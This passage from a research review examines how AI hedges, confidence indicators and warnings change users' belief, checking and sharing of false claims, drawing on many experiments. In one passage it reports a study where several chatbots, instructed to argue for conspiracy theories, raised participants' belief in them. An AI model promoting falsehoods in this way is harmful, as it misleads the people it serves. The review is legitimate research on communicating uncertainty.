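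Blanchard and colleagues point out that the companies posting these disclaimers also promote their products as reliable, which undercuts the warning.

### Effects on spread

Nahar's 2024 experiment is the most direct evidence on whether people pass claims on. Taken at face value, it implies that a general warning does not change r, the share of users who repeat a false claim, so the number of false beliefs in the tram example stays at 1,000.

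A small reduction is also consistent with the data. If a notice lowered users' belief in the claim from 60% to 55%, r would fall from 20% to 18.75%, and false beliefs among hearers would fall from 1,000 to about 938. An experiment with one decision per person would need about 16,000 people per group to detect that reliably. An experiment with 419 people and a share button would almost certainly not detect it.

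A general warning that AI can make mistakes does little for people who hear a claim secondhand. The warning appears on the screen separately from the claim, so someone who repeats the claim or copies the text will normally leave it out.

Outside the laboratory, some lawyers have repeated false AI claims despite their professional duty to check them. In the Canadian custody case *Zhang v Chen* (2024), a lawyer submitted citations that ChatGPT had fabricated, and the court ordered the lawyer to pay costs. By May 2026, a public database cited by Blanchard and colleagues listed 1,434 legal cases worldwide involving AI hallucinations. The database can't show how many false citations were prevented by warnings, because lawyers don't file the ones they catch.

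## Hedges attached to a particular answer

Unlike a general warning, a hedge appears next to the claim in doubt, so users don't have to work out which answer it applies to. They still have to notice the hedge and adjust their beliefs.

Researchers have tested the effects of many kinds of hedge on the person who asked the question, usually by measuring whether that person adopts the answer or checks it. Their results are relevant to r, the share of users who repeat a false claim, only to the extent that believing a claim affects whether users repeat it.

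### First-person and impersonal hedges

"I'm not sure, but" and "It's unclear, but" express about the same doubt, but only the first attributes it to the assistant. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) compared the two in an experiment. The researchers gave 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions that few lay people could answer from memory, and let them use any source they liked. One group worked without AI. The other three also saw answers presented as coming from a fictional search engine. The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and half of them were wrong.

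One of the three groups saw plain answers that began with "Yes" or "No". For the other two, the researchers replaced that opening in half of the answers with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but it seems like") or impersonal ("It's unclear, but it seems like"). They chose the hedged answers at random, so a hedge did not indicate that an answer was wrong.

| Group | People | Same answer as the AI | Correct answer | Willingness to use the system (1 to 5) |
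|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 114 | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |
| Plain answers | 104 | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| Impersonal hedges | 94 | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| First-person hedges | 92 | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |

First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure" significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy compared with plain answers. Impersonal hedges such as "It's unclear" changed both in the same direction, but not significantly. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy, so these results don't establish that first-person hedges work better. The groups differed only in willingness to use the system, which was lower with first-person hedges.

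People who saw impersonal hedges agreed with 84.7% of the unhedged answers and 70.9% of the hedged ones, a significant drop. Among people who saw first-person hedges, agreement fell from 79.5% to 73.4%, which was not significant. First-person hedges may therefore have made people warier of the whole system, while impersonal hedges made them doubt the particular answer. Participants' comments fit this interpretation. About 21% of the first-person group attributed the hedges to the limits of the AI itself, compared with 7% of the impersonal group, who more often thought that the question was hard or the sources conflicted. A few people thought the hedges were there to avoid liability or to make the AI seem human, which gives them little reason to doubt the claim.

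Kim and colleagues designed their hedges around a marketing study by Oba and Berger, who found that a personal hedge such as "I feel like" persuades people more than "It feels like". On that evidence, first-person hedges should weaken a claim less, but Kim and colleagues found the opposite. They suggest that first-person wording makes people engage more with a message, and here the message expressed doubt.

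People who saw answers without hedges agreed with about 67% of the wrong ones, compared with 52% when the wrong answers carried an impersonal hedge and 48% when they carried a first-person hedge. About 35% of people without AI gave the same wrong answers. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that about half of users still adopt a false answer after reading that the assistant is unsure of it.

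The repetition rates invented for the tram example (30% of believers and 5% of doubters) give a rough estimate of the effect on spread. If 67% of users believe a false claim, about 22% repeat it. If a first-person hedge lowers belief to 48%, 17% repeat it, which is about a fifth fewer, as the example assumed. However, choosing "yes" in a medical quiz differs somewhat from believing a story about a tram line, and people may need less conviction to repeat the story.

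Hedges led some people to check the answers. People in the first-person group reported doing their own internet search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones, a significant difference. In the impersonal group, people spent about 23 seconds longer on questions whose answers were hedged. Participants may have overreported checking, however. They said they had relied on reading the linked sources in 64% to 72% of cases but clicked a link in only 31% to 35%, perhaps because some counted reading the titles.

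### Labels, percentages and remarks about sources

An assistant can also show its confidence outside the sentence, as a label or a percentage. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested several such formats on 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw a screenshot of one question with either a right or a wrong answer. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The wrong plant advice was to water the plant every day and put it in direct sunlight.

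Some people saw no indicator. Others saw a label of high or low confidence, the same label in a more prominent speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), icons for the sources, or source icons with a sentence about how much the sources agreed. The doubtful version of that sentence is a source-based hedge. For the plant, users were told that few sources gave the same instructions and were advised to double-check.

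People who saw a sign of low confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.62 out of 5, compared with 3.77 for those who saw a sign of high confidence. The difference is statistically significant but small, about a sixth of a standard deviation. Correct answers were also rated 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62, so the sign of confidence affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right. Showing confidence as a label, bubble, percentage or sentence made no significant difference to the ratings or to the gap between high and low confidence.

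Warren and colleagues then told everyone whether the answer had been right and asked again about trust. The effect of the indicators was no longer statistically significant (p = .115), while people who learned that the answer was right trusted the chatbot far more than those who learned it was wrong. For repetition, the relevant effect is the one measured before this feedback, because people who repeat a false claim usually haven't learned that it is false. The woman in the tram example, for instance, had only the assistant's answer and any hedge attached to it.

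After learning the truth, participants also rated how likely they were to recommend the chatbot to others. The type of indicator made no significant difference (p = .364), but correctness did, with an average rating of 3.32 out of 5 after a right answer and 1.60 after a wrong one. This question is the experiment's closest measure of word of mouth, but it is weak evidence about r because it concerned the chatbot rather than the claim, and people answered it only once they knew the truth.

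The effects may have been small partly because participants looked at a single screenshot and had nothing to decide. They had less reason to attend to a confidence label than Kim's participants, who had a question to answer.

The word "confidence" can also confuse people. Before the experiment, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users aged 16 to 29 and showed them designs with confidence ratings. Some understood a percentage as the probability that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already verified the answer, so she didn't have to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. Eight people are too few to show how common each interpretation is, but the interpretations lead to different behaviour. Someone who takes "85% confident"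 to mean "85% of this answer comes from the source" has no reason to doubt the claim if the source is wrong.

People interpret "very confident" and "possible" differently, according to earlier work that Warren and colleagues cite, including a 2025 study by Mark Steyvers and colleagues.

Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact. In the experiment, percentages produced the lowest initial trust. It was significantly lower than with labels, but only by about an eighth of a standard deviation.

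### Doubt in words and doubt in numbers

Researchers who study official statistics have compared verbal and numerical expressions of uncertainty for longer, usually because they worry that admitting uncertainty will reduce public trust. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), 1,122 people read a short text with an estimate of British unemployment, the number of tigers in India, or global warming since 1880. One group read only the estimate. A second also read a numerical range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 for an unemployment estimate of 1,484,000. A third read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

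The range made the number seem somewhat more uncertain but did not significantly reduce trust in it (4.31 against 4.52 for the bare estimate). The verbal statement reduced trust to 3.51, a drop of three quarters of a standard deviation. It also slightly reduced trust in the people who wrote the report, though this effect did not appear in a second experiment.

The second experiment also varied the degree of doubt, from "slightly" to "somewhat" to "a lot" higher or lower, with narrower and wider ranges to match. This did not significantly change how uncertain the number seemed. Van der Bles and colleagues conclude that whether and how a text expresses uncertainty matters more than how much uncertainty it expresses, at least when readers have no context for judging the amount. If the same holds for AI answers, an assistant may gain little by distinguishing "I'm slightly unsure" from "I'm very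 unsure".

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern among 10,519 people in 12 countries. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, participants read that about 17% of infected people aged 70 to 80 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% may have slightly lowered trust in the number but did not change trust in the source. Saying that the figure was uncertain without giving a range could lower both. In a second study of 2,309 people in Britain, giving a range with a forecast also had little effect on trust.

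Single hedging words have less effect than a separate statement of uncertainty. According to Kerr and colleagues, earlier experiments found that "estimated" or "around" did not change trust in a number, and that "may" and "possibly" did not change how credible people found a statement. On this evidence, "The engineers may have moved the track to avoid a plague pit" would cast less doubt on the plague pit story than a separate sentence saying that the assistant is unsure of the reason.

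These researchers treated a loss of trust as a drawback, because their statistics were the best available. A hedge on a false claim is meant to reduce trust, so the verbal statement they advise against might be more useful there. But the comparison with AI answers is loose, because a range around an unemployment figure implies that the truth is close to the estimate, whereas "I'm about 40% confident" in the plague pit means that the whole story may be false. Readers may react more strongly to that kind of number than to a range.

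### Marking a word, a step or the whole answer

An assistant may be sure of some claims in an answer and unsure of others. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether it helps to show users which parts of an answer are uncertain. They gave 192 American graduates with experience of AI eight difficult medical questions, along with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. The design follows that of Kim and colleagues. Participants could open the links in an answer or search the web in a panel beside it.

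A quarter of the participants saw no estimate of uncertainty. The second group saw one percentage for the whole answer, shown as a bar. The third saw the answer as a diagram, with a central claim, the arguments for and against it, and a percentage for each. The fourth saw individual words shaded red, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability.

| What the uncertainty applied to | Same answer as the AI | Opened a link | Searched the web | Correct answer |
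|---|---|---|---|---|
| None shown | 67.4% | 55.7% | 34.2% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | No significant change | No significant change | 61.7% |
| Each step in the argument | 66.9% | 31.8% | 24.7% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 73.0% | No significant change | No significant change | 64.8% |

Shading the words significantly raised agreement with the AI, by similar amounts whether its answer was right or wrong. The diagram barely changed agreement but significantly reduced both kinds of checking. One participant saw no need to verify the answers because the tool seemed to summarise all the key information. None of the formats significantly changed accuracy.

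More detailed information about uncertainty therefore made people more trusting in one respect and less inclined to check. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge reliability without leaving the page. Accuracy stayed the same, so if this is right, their judgements were no better than those of people who checked.

One possible explanation for the result with shaded words is that readers treated the unshaded words as verified. A word can also have a low probability when the claim itself isn't doubtful. The model may have split the probability between "avoid" and "bypass" while giving the plague pit a high probability. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, highlighted words seemed to make people less likely to follow wrong advice, perhaps because they had already given their own answers.

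Villavicencio's experiment can't separate the effect of the level of detail from the effect of its presentation, because each group saw a different kind of display as well as a different amount of information. The percentages in the bar and the diagram also came from asking the model, while the shading came from word probabilities. Villavicencio and colleagues chose this to reflect current methods, but it means a plainer way of marking doubtful words might work better.

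### Hedges on the wrong answers and on the right ones

The effect of hedges also depends on which answers contain them. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested this in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* by varying who decided which answers to hedge. They used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person sees a target pattern and tells an AI which of 24 similar-looking pieces to place. The AI, GPT-4.1, can see the pieces but not the pattern. In these recordings, it chose the right piece only about 36% of the time.

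The researchers asked 210 people in Britain to take the place of the person giving instructions. They read the conversation up to one of the AI's messages, rated how likely it was that the AI had picked the right piece, and chose to go ahead, undo the move, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction. Each person saw one of five versions, with 41 to 43 people per version.

| What participants saw | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves |
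|---|---|---|
| The AI's own message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| The message plus a description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Message, description and hedges placed by the researchers | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Message, description and hedges placed by the model's uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| The AI's own message, with the board visible | 64.8% | 30.1% |

With the AI's own messages, people accepted wrong moves as often as right ones, and they rated the AI's apparent confidence at 85.5 out of 100. A plain statement already sounds confident, which may be why a sign of high confidence adds so little. Describing the piece significantly reduced acceptance of wrong moves, because people could compare the description with their instruction. But a user who asks a factual question, such as why a tram line bends, usually has nothing to compare the answer with.

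In the third version, the researchers put hedges on about half of the wrong moves and on none of the correct ones. Acceptance of the hedged moves fell from 59% to 34% (p = .014). People who saw these hedges did about as well as people who could see the board. A real assistant can't place hedges this way, because if it knew which of its claims were false, it would have no need to state them.

The fourth version used the model's own doubt. In a separate request, the researchers asked the model how likely each of the 24 pieces was to be the intended one. They summarised the spread of these probabilities as entropy:

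H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the probability the model gives to a piece, and the sum runs over all 24 pieces. H is 0 if the model gives one piece all the probability, and about 1.39 if it splits the probability evenly among four pieces. The researchers added a hedge whenever H exceeded 1.34, a threshold they chose to make the share of hedged moves match the model's overall error rate.

The model's hedges appeared on 29 wrong moves and 13 correct ones. Acceptance of the wrong moves fell from 57% to 41%, which was not significant (p = .22). Acceptance of the correct moves fell from 87% to 49%. Poelitz and colleagues did not test this larger fall for significance, so its size is uncertain. People were significantly worse at telling right moves from wrong ones with the model's hedges than with hedges in the right places. They also seemed worse than with a description and no hedge, but this difference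 was not significant.

The hedges did badly because they relied on a poor signal. About 69% of the hedged moves were wrong, but so were about 64% of all moves, so the hedges were placed almost at random. Entropy predicted the model's errors only slightly better than chance. When the researchers added look-alike pieces to the board, the model's error rate rose from 19% to 50%, but its uncertainty barely changed. It often became sure of the wrong look-alike instead of splitting its confidence between the candidates, much as a model can be sure of a popular legend.

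At the repetition rates in the tram example, a fall in belief from 59% to 34% would cut repetition of a false claim by about a third, from 19.8% to 13.5%. A fall from 87% to 49% would cut repetition of a true claim by slightly more, from 26.8% to 17.3%. If users treat claims as these participants treated moves, hedging a true claim could reduce its repetition at least as much as hedging a false one.

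Whether random hedges do more good than harm depends on how often the assistant is wrong. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, a first-person hedge raised people's accuracy by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when the AI was right. At those rates, randomly placed first-person hedges improve overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 26% of the time. Impersonal hedges raised accuracy by 15.2 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 11.7 when it was right, so their threshold is about 43%. These thresholds are rough, because neither group was significantly more accurate on hedged answers than on unhedged ones. The AI in that experiment was wrong half the time, which favours almost anything that makes people doubt it.

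In the earlier experiment, people who saw first-person hedges were significantly more accurate than people who saw none. Poelitz and colleagues describe the experiment as showing that hedges lowered acceptance without improving accuracy, which is true when hedged and unhedged answers are compared within a group. Part of the gain in accuracy may have come from the hedges making people warier in general, which would help much less with an assistant that is usually right.

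### Effects on the claims without a hedge

The formula for false beliefs assumes that hedging some claims doesn't make the unhedged ones more believable. Both experiments offer some evidence on this, although neither tested it directly.

In Kim's experiment, people who saw no hedges went along with about 67% of the wrong answers. People who saw impersonal hedges on some answers went along with the same share of the unhedged wrong answers, but people who saw first-person hedges went along with only 56% of the unhedged wrong answers. The first-person hedges seem to have made people doubt the unhedged answers too.

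In the puzzle experiment, hedging some moves had mixed effects on whether people accepted the unhedged wrong ones. When the researchers placed hedges on other moves, people accepted 37% of the unhedged wrong moves, compared with 51% when there were no hedges. With the model's own hedges, acceptance of unhedged wrong moves rose from 56% to 62%. The rise may be due to chance, but this version was the closest to what a real assistant could do. If hedges do make the remaining false claims more believable, that would matter a great deal, since most false claims have no hedge.

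Participants saw only a short series of answers in one sitting. Someone who uses an assistant every day has much longer to learn whether its hedged answers are wrong more often, and may come to trust answers without hedges.

### Hedges and checking in real conversations

Laboratory participants know that someone is studying their answers. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) instead examines 489,283 exchanges from two public collections of chatbot conversations, each consisting of an assistant's answer and the user's next message. In 368,644 of them, the user replied to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. A language model sorted these replies by whether the user accepted the answer, checked it (for example, "What is your source?") or challenged it. Another program searched the answers for phrases that express uncertainty.

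Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers. The ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher after an answer with an uncertainty cue than after one without, with a margin of 7% to 14%. For example, if 10 users normally check for every 100 who accept, 11 would check after an uncertainty cue. The ratio of challenging to accepting was 4% higher. Both differences are small, though statistically clear because the sample is so large. In conversations that began with a request for technical help, the ratio of checking to accepting was 8% higher after an uncertainty cue, but the ratio of challenging to accepting was 14% lower. Users told that a fix might not work seem more inclined to ask about it than to dispute it.

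The logs can't show that hedges caused the extra checking. Assistants may hedge more on difficult questions, and users may ask more about those questions however the answer is worded. Biswas and Lin adjusted for topic, model, answer length and position in the conversation, but not for difficulty. The eleven answer features they examined, including uncertainty, together predicted the user's reaction only slightly better than chance (an average AUROC of 0.55).

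The study also counts users as checking a claim only if they ask the assistant that made it. Someone who searches the web and then continues the conversation is counted as accepting the answer. Users who stop typing, like the woman who reads about the plague pit and goes to dinner, don't appear in the data, whether or not the hedge made them doubtful.

Hedges based on sources also have a problem, because the answers in the logs rarely linked to any. About 32% of the answers appealed to research, reports, experts or some other authority, or perhaps 21% after correcting for errors in the program that found these appeals. Only 1.3% contained a web address. A remark that "few sources agree" is less useful if the user can't open the sources.

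### Wordings compared

The experiments used different tasks and measures, so the effect sizes in this table are not directly comparable. "Significant" means the researchers tested the result and found it unlikely to be due to chance.

| Wording or format | Study | Tested effect on the person who asked | Onward repetition measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, but" | Kim and colleagues | Agreement with the AI fell from 80.9% to 74.8% (significant) | No |
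| "It's unclear, but" | Kim and colleagues | Agreement fell from 80.9% to 77.6% (not significant) | No |
| High or low confidence, as a label, percentage or remark about sources | Warren and colleagues | Rated accuracy 3.62 with low confidence, 3.77 with high (significant); reliance not measured | No, only willingness to recommend the chatbot |
| Statement that a figure is uncertain | van der Bles and colleagues | Trust in the figure fell from 4.52 to 3.51 (significant); reliance not measured | No |
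| Numerical range around a figure | van der Bles and colleagues | Trust fell from 4.52 to 4.31 (not significant); reliance not measured | No |
| One percentage for the whole answer | Villavicencio and colleagues | Agreement fell from 67.4% to 65.7% (not significant) | No |
| A percentage for each step | Villavicencio and colleagues | Agreement unchanged; opening of links fell from 55.7% to 31.8% (significant) | No |
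| Shading on uncertain words | Villavicencio and colleagues | Agreement rose from 67.4% to 73.0% (significant) | No |
| Hedge placed only on known errors | Poelitz and colleagues | Acceptance of hedged wrong moves fell from 59% to 34% (significant) | No |
| Hedge placed by the model's uncertainty | Poelitz and colleagues | Acceptance of hedged wrong moves fell from 57% to 41% (not significant), and of hedged correct moves from 87% to 49% (not tested) | No |
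| Any uncertainty cue in a real conversation | Biswas and Lin | Ratio of checking to accepting 10% higher (significant, but not shown to be caused by the cue) | No |

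## How expressed doubt changes the decision to share

The tram example assumed that a hedge cuts the proportion of users who repeat a false claim, r, from 20% to 16%. That was a guess, because the experiments on hedged answers measured only belief, reliance or checking. The evidence on sharing comes mostly from social media posts and news headlines, and it is mixed. Twitter users passed on hedged research findings less often than confident ones, but people in another experiment became more willing to share two false headlines after reading that ChatGPT couldn't determine whether they were true.

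### Hedged research findings on Twitter

*Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion* (Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies that gave reasons to expect hedging to either reduce or increase sharing. Hedged company posts were shared less, and hedged comments on New York Times articles got fewer recommendations from readers. But readers found restaurant reviews more reliable when the reviewer expressed some doubt, and members of the US House of Representatives had higher public approval when they expressed uncertainty in debates.

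To study science news, the researchers collected posts from November 2017 to January 2023 that contained phrases such as "study shows" or "new paper". A language model trained on human ratings scored how uncertain each post sounded on a seven-point scale. The main analysis covered 2,162,661 posts from 888,352 accounts.

Posts that were one standard deviation more uncertain than an account's usual posts received about 4% fewer retweets, after adjusting for post length, emotional language, year and follower count. Without the adjustments, the drop was 2%. For comparison, posts with one standard deviation more moral and emotional wording, which earlier research had linked to sharing, received 1.6% more retweets.

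Accounts that generally sounded more uncertain received about 10% fewer retweets per standard deviation of uncertainty, but these accounts may differ from others in many ways. Comparing tweets from the same account removes most of those differences. However, a researcher may hedge a weak or dull finding and state a striking one boldly, so followers may be responding to the finding rather than the hedge.

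### Two versions of the same post

Stavrova and colleagues addressed that problem in an experiment with 292 people. They took ten of the posts at random and had ChatGPT write a more certain and a less certain version of each. In the certain version of one post, a study "unequivocally demonstrates" that a probiotic "significantly enhances" the absorption of amino acids. In the uncertain version, the study suggests that it "might potentially enhance" absorption. Each participant read the certain version of five posts and the uncertain version of the other five.

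Participants rated how likely they were to share each post from 1 ("definitely not") to 7 ("definitely yes"). The average was 3.26 for the confident versions and 2.99 for the hedged ones, a gap of 0.22 standard deviations. Trust in the post fell by more, from 4.38 to 3.91 (0.39 standard deviations). People also expected their followers to find the hedged posts less useful and less interesting.

Two rough conversions allow a comparison with the tram example. In the Twitter data, retweets fell by about 10% per point on the uncertainty scale, or 5% without the adjustments. The hedged and confident versions differed by 1.87 points, which corresponds to about 18% fewer retweets (1 − 0.90^1.87), or about 9% fewer on the unadjusted figure. For the experiment, if willingness to share follows a bell curve and 20% of people would repeat the confident version, moving the curve down by 0.22 standard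 deviations leaves about 14%, a fall of more than a quarter. The fall of a fifth in the tram example lies within the range of these estimates.

The range probably overstates the effect of a hedge in an ordinary AI answer. "Unequivocally demonstrates" is stronger than a plain statement, so part of the gap may come from the emphasis in one version and only part from the doubt in the other. A plain answer such as "The engineers moved the track to avoid a plague pit" falls between the emphatic version and the doubtful one.

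Neither study varied whether the claims were true. Both versions of a post reported the same finding, and the researchers did not check which findings were correct. The results show that people share hedged claims less, but the effect may be as large for true claims as for false ones. The paper treats reduced sharing as a drawback for scientists who want their findings to reach people. The same drawback applies when an AI assistant hedges a correct answer.

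An outright correction doesn't necessarily reduce sharing more than a hedge does. In *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) showed about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore real photographs with false captions. Some participants then received links to evidence, some a written explanation, and some a conversation with a fact-checking chatbot that ended in a verdict. Each method lowered willingness to share the false claims by about 0.12 standard deviations. That is roughly half the effect of the hedged wording, but the comparison can't show that hedges work better than corrections, because people may have stronger reasons to share photographs with political captions than a finding about probiotics.

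### An unsure verdict on a false headline

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite effect in an experiment with 2,159 Americans. Participants saw 40 real political headlines, half of them true. Some said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would consider sharing it online. The researchers asked the two groups different questions because asking people about truth can change what they are willing to share.

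One group saw only the headlines. Another saw ChatGPT's opinion below each headline, a third could click a button to read that opinion, and a fourth saw fact-checks written by people. GPT-3.5 generated the ChatGPT opinions in January 2023 when asked whether each claim was likely to be true.

ChatGPT correctly rejected 18 of the 20 false headlines, but its opinions did not significantly improve discernment in either belief or sharing. Human fact-checks did improve it, widening the gap between true and false headlines by 18 points for belief and 9 points for sharing.

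In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers then grouped the headlines by ChatGPT's verdict. ChatGPT was unsure about two false headlines. People who saw its unsure opinion were 9.12 percentage points more likely to believe these headlines than people who saw the headlines alone (p = .03), and 9.77 points more likely to say they would share them (p = .05). If r rose by that much in the tram example, it would reach about 0.30, above the 0.23 at which hedging starts to produce more false beliefs than a flat statement.

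Two headlines are weak evidence, however many people read them, because any oddity in either headline, or in what ChatGPT wrote about it, could produce the whole effect. Both came from satirical websites and made supporters of Donald Trump look bad. One was about a group of Black Trump supporters who had supposedly turned out to be wearing blackface, and the other was about a Trump voter who wanted Taco Bell closed for "being too Mexican".

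The rise in sharing also extended beyond the headlines that ChatGPT was unsure about. A supplementary regression put the rise at 7.8 points for the two false headlines it was unsure about, 4.7 points for the false headlines it had rejected, and 4.5 points for the true headlines it was unsure about. On these estimates, only about three of the eight points came from the doubt itself. DeVerna and colleagues kept the additional rises out of their main results because a simpler comparison of averages did not confirm them. The regression also failed to produce a standard error for some terms involving the two-headline group. The effect on belief looks more specific to doubt, since belief rose 9.8 points for the two false headlines ChatGPT was unsure about and 2.9 points for those it had rejected.

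### What "unsure" implied about the truth

ChatGPT was unsure about far more true headlines than false ones, as the paper's counts show.

| ChatGPT's verdict | True headlines | False headlines | Share of these headlines that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | 0 | 100% |
| Unsure | 13 | 2 | 87% |
| False | 4 | 18 | 18% |

An unsure verdict was therefore good evidence that a headline was true. Of the 15 headlines that received one, 13 were true, and 13/15 is about 87%. In general, a hedge changes the odds that a claim is true as follows:

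Odds after the hedge = odds before × (share of true claims that get a hedge ÷ share of false claims that get one)

ChatGPT was unsure about 65% of the true headlines and 10% of the false ones, so its doubt multiplied the odds that a headline was true by 6.5. A reader who had given a headline a 20% chance of being true (odds of 1 to 4) should have raised that to about 62%. The 6.5 is a rough figure because there were only 20 headlines of each kind, but the direction is clear. Doubt has the opposite effect when an assistant hedges its wrong answers more often than its right ones. The models in Sadi and colleagues' study hedged 11.1% of right answers and 24.7% of wrong ones, so a hedge multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 0.45 and should lower a reader's estimate from 50% to 31%.

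The pattern came from which headlines GPT-3.5 could assess. The false headlines were mostly absurd, so it could reject them as implausible. Many of the true ones reported events from August and September 2022 that its training data did not cover, such as a retired police officer's sentence for the January 6 riot. It answered that this was possible but that it had no information.

Participants may not have reasoned this way. Nobody told them which headlines were true until the experiment ended, so they had no counts to work from. If they had taken "unsure" as a sign of truth, they should also have believed the 13 true headlines more, but that belief rose by only about one point, which was not significant. It had room to rise, since the human fact-checks raised belief in true headlines by 15.6 points.

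A simpler explanation is that a hedge can raise belief in a claim the reader had thought unlikely. Someone who dismisses a headline about closing Taco Bell may reconsider after reading that it is possible. ChatGPT's opinion on that headline granted that a person with racist views might want such a thing, a much weaker claim than that a particular voter had demanded it. An assistant could do the same for the plague pit by replying, "I can't confirm this, but engineers sometimes had to route lines around old burial grounds." Someone who had laughed at the story would then have a reason to take it seriously. ChatGPT's opinion on the Taco Bell headline also advised readers to verify the claim before sharing it, but this evidently didn't outweigh whatever made people more willing to share.

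This explanation doesn't fit perfectly either. If "unsure" pulled everyone towards the middle, belief in the true headlines should have fallen, because it started much higher, but it did not.

### An unverifiable verdict from a newer model

GPT-3.5 is out of date, and the closest test with a newer model found the opposite for trust. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, had 705 Americans discuss political headlines with a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 that could search the web. Each person rated eight headlines from 1 (completely distrust) to 5 (completely trust), before and after discussing each one with the chatbot. The chatbot opened with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable.

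When a chatbot called a false headline unverifiable, trust in that headline fell by 0.49 points in one study and 0.66 in the other. A correct verdict of "false" lowered trust by 0.78 and 0.85 points, so the drop from "unverifiable" was between three fifths and four fifths as large. Calling a true headline unverifiable lowered trust by 0.63 points in one study and raised it by 0.19 in the other. The averages for "unverifiable" come from fewer ratings than those for correct verdicts, because the chatbots gave the right verdict between 80% and 91% of the time.

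He and colleagues suggest three reasons for the difference from the earlier experiment. Their chatbot had web search and instructions for fact-checking, their headlines were all recent, and their participants could ask the chatbot questions instead of reading a fixed opinion. Web search may matter most, because a model that searches for a story and finds nothing has evidence against it, while the doubt of a model that can't search mostly reflects when its training ended. "I searched and found no source for this" should therefore lower belief in the plague pit more than "I don't have information about this", although both are hedges.

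He and colleagues measured trust but not sharing, so their results don't show whether the rise in sharing would recur with a current model. They also had no group that rated the headlines twice without a chatbot.

### Reasons for sharing besides belief

Sharing and belief can move separately, as they did in Nahar and colleagues' experiment with a general warning.

Stavrova and colleagues asked participants how much they trusted each post, how useful it would be to their followers or friends, and how interesting those people would find it. All three ratings predicted willingness to share. Expected interest and usefulness appeared to predict it more strongly than trust did, but the differences were not significant. Interest and usefulness were also so closely correlated (0.87) that the experiment can't clearly separate their effects. A hedge lowered both, which suggests that some people don't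 share a hedged claim because they expect it to be less interesting or useful to others.

Doubt may be less likely to stop people from repeating the plague pit claim than a finding about probiotics, because the plague pit claim has little practical use but makes a good story. Someone might also pass on a health warning they think is probably false to a friend who takes the drug in question.

Reputation can discourage people from sharing. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 1,272 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each person discussed it with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Grok 4, which was told to argue either for or against the theory. Before and after the conversation, participants wrote a social media post about the theory and said how likely they were to share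 it publicly, but they did not publish the posts.

Claude, Gemini and Grok raised belief by 16 to 23 points on a 100-point scale when they argued for the theory, and lowered it by 17 to 25 points when they argued against it. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories, and belief fell by 14 points even when the model was instructed to raise it.

Willingness to post followed a different pattern. The share of people willing to post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after conversations that argued against it. The share rose by only 4 to 9 points when the three models that complied argued for it, and none of these rises was significant. Changes in participants' belief correlated only moderately with changes in what they would post (0.41 when the model argued for the theory and 0.34 when it argued against). Arguing against the theory still had the larger effect on willingness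 to post among people whose belief had not moved towards the model's position.

Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious about what they say in public than about what they believe, because passing on a falsehood can damage their reputation. The models in their experiment did not hedge, so this is indirect evidence about hedging. If hedges prompt the same caution, they could stop some people from repeating a claim they still believe. The caution may be weaker among friends than in a public post, since a minor mistake among friends does little damage to a person's reputation.

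In a survey by Warren and colleagues, 52.2% of respondents said one reason they double-check AI answers is to make sure the information is accurate before they pass it on. A hedge might prompt this check, although people may overstate how often they check.

The same survey listed discussing an answer with a friend, colleague or relative among the ways to verify it. A user who does this because of a hedge repeats the claim to test it. If a hedge prompts the woman to ask her friends, "Is it true that the tram goes round a plague pit?", it has raised r, although her question also conveys the doubt.

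### When a hedge should lower, leave or raise sharing

The Twitter experiment compared a hedged claim with a confident version of the same claim, while the headline experiment compared an unsure opinion with no opinion at all, so both results can be right. A hedge is likely to make users less willing to repeat a claim that the AI would otherwise have stated confidently, but it may make them more willing to repeat a rumour they already doubted.

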